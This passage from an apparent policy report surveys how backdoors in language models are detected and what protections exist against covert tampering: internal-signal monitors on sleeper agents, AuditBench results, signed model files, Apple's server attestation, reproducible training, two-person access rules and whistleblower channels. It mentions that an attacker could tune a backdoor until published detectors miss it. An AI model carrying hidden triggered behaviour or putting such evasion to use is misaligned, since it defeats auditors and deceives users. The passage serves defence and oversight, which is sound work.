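A monitor can also track a model's internal signals while the model runs. In tests on sleeper agents, simple monitors rated a prompt containing the cue as more suspicious than one without it more than 99% of the time, according to the review of latent compromise. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at Inria in Paris, separated prompts with and without the cue almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, where the cue triggered a switch to French or German. These monitors raise the alarm only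 when somebody uses the cue. A company running a downloaded model could install one, but only the provider could do so for a hosted model.

All these results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, usually with simple methods. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that detectors' success depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the backdoor into the model. An intelligence agency could download the published detectors and adjust its backdoor until none of them detected it. With an open-weight model, however, the backdoor would also have to evade detectors invented after the model's release.

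White-box inspection, which looks at a model's internal signals, can reveal less than clever questioning. In AuditBench, the best questioning tools found more hidden behaviours than any white-box tool. One white-box tool, meant to make the models more honest, led them to report faults they did not have. The main benefit of having the weights is that an investigator can use both approaches.

### Protections, and who has them

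A signed release lets users check that a file came from the developer and has not been altered since. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue, and Google helped develop the open-source tool for doing so. Hugging Face, where most people download open models, displays a fingerprint for each file, so two users can check that they have the same one. These checks protect against a thief or a dishonest website, but not against a change made by the developer, because the developer would sign the altered file.

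Hosted models need a different safeguard because users never receive the file. Apple built one into Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for iPhones. Apple publishes a permanent record of the software its servers may run, and a phone will not send data to a server running anything else. Apple also designed the system so that it cannot steer one person's requests to a special server. If ChatGPT or Claude worked this way, and the record covered the weights and the system prompt, a secret change for one telephone company would be much harder to make. However, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less freedom to adjust their models quickly, including to fix security flaws.

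Reproducible training would go further, since outsiders could repeat the training and see whether they got the same model. The non-profit EleutherAI released its Pythia research models with their code and copies saved throughout training, which let Souly and colleagues restart one model's training from the halfway point. An auditor could use the same approach to check a few stretches of a large model's training without paying to repeat all of it.

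Among the big American companies, Nvidia comes closest to full openness, because it publishes datasets and training recipes along with its Nemotron models. OpenAI has not published the training data for gpt-oss, nor has Google for Gemma or Meta for Llama. They have commercial and legal reasons for withholding it, including copyright lawsuits.

Outside audits mostly look for things other than backdoors, and even CAISI's successor has no stated task of looking for them in American models. In December 2026, Nvidia announced a Model Risk Bench, with contributions from Microsoft, to help companies assess the models they use. Anthropic has done more than its competitors to develop audits for hidden aims, and several of its researchers worked on AuditBench. But the experiments suggest that an auditor most needs the post-training data, and none of these companies has announced that it lets an independent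 auditor read all of it.

Internal access controls limit how many people can alter a model alone. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its research models' weights required approval from more than one person, and Anthropic announced a similar two-person rule in 2025. Both companies were mainly worried about theft, and Anthropic said its standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. A two-person rule would hinder an agency that had recruited only one employee, but it would do little against a chief executive who had agreed to help and could tell both people to approve the change. It is also unclear whether the companies guard system prompts and filters as closely as weights, although an employee could use either to change what the public receives.

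If the company's leaders are part of the secret, exposure depends on an employee being willing to speak. OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by numbers of deaths and injuries or by very large financial losses, so slightly insecure code for one foreign company might not qualify. An internal channel would also be a poor choice for an engineer who suspected the people running it. The engineer would first have to recognise that an odd dataset or a special setting for one customer was more than ordinary product work.
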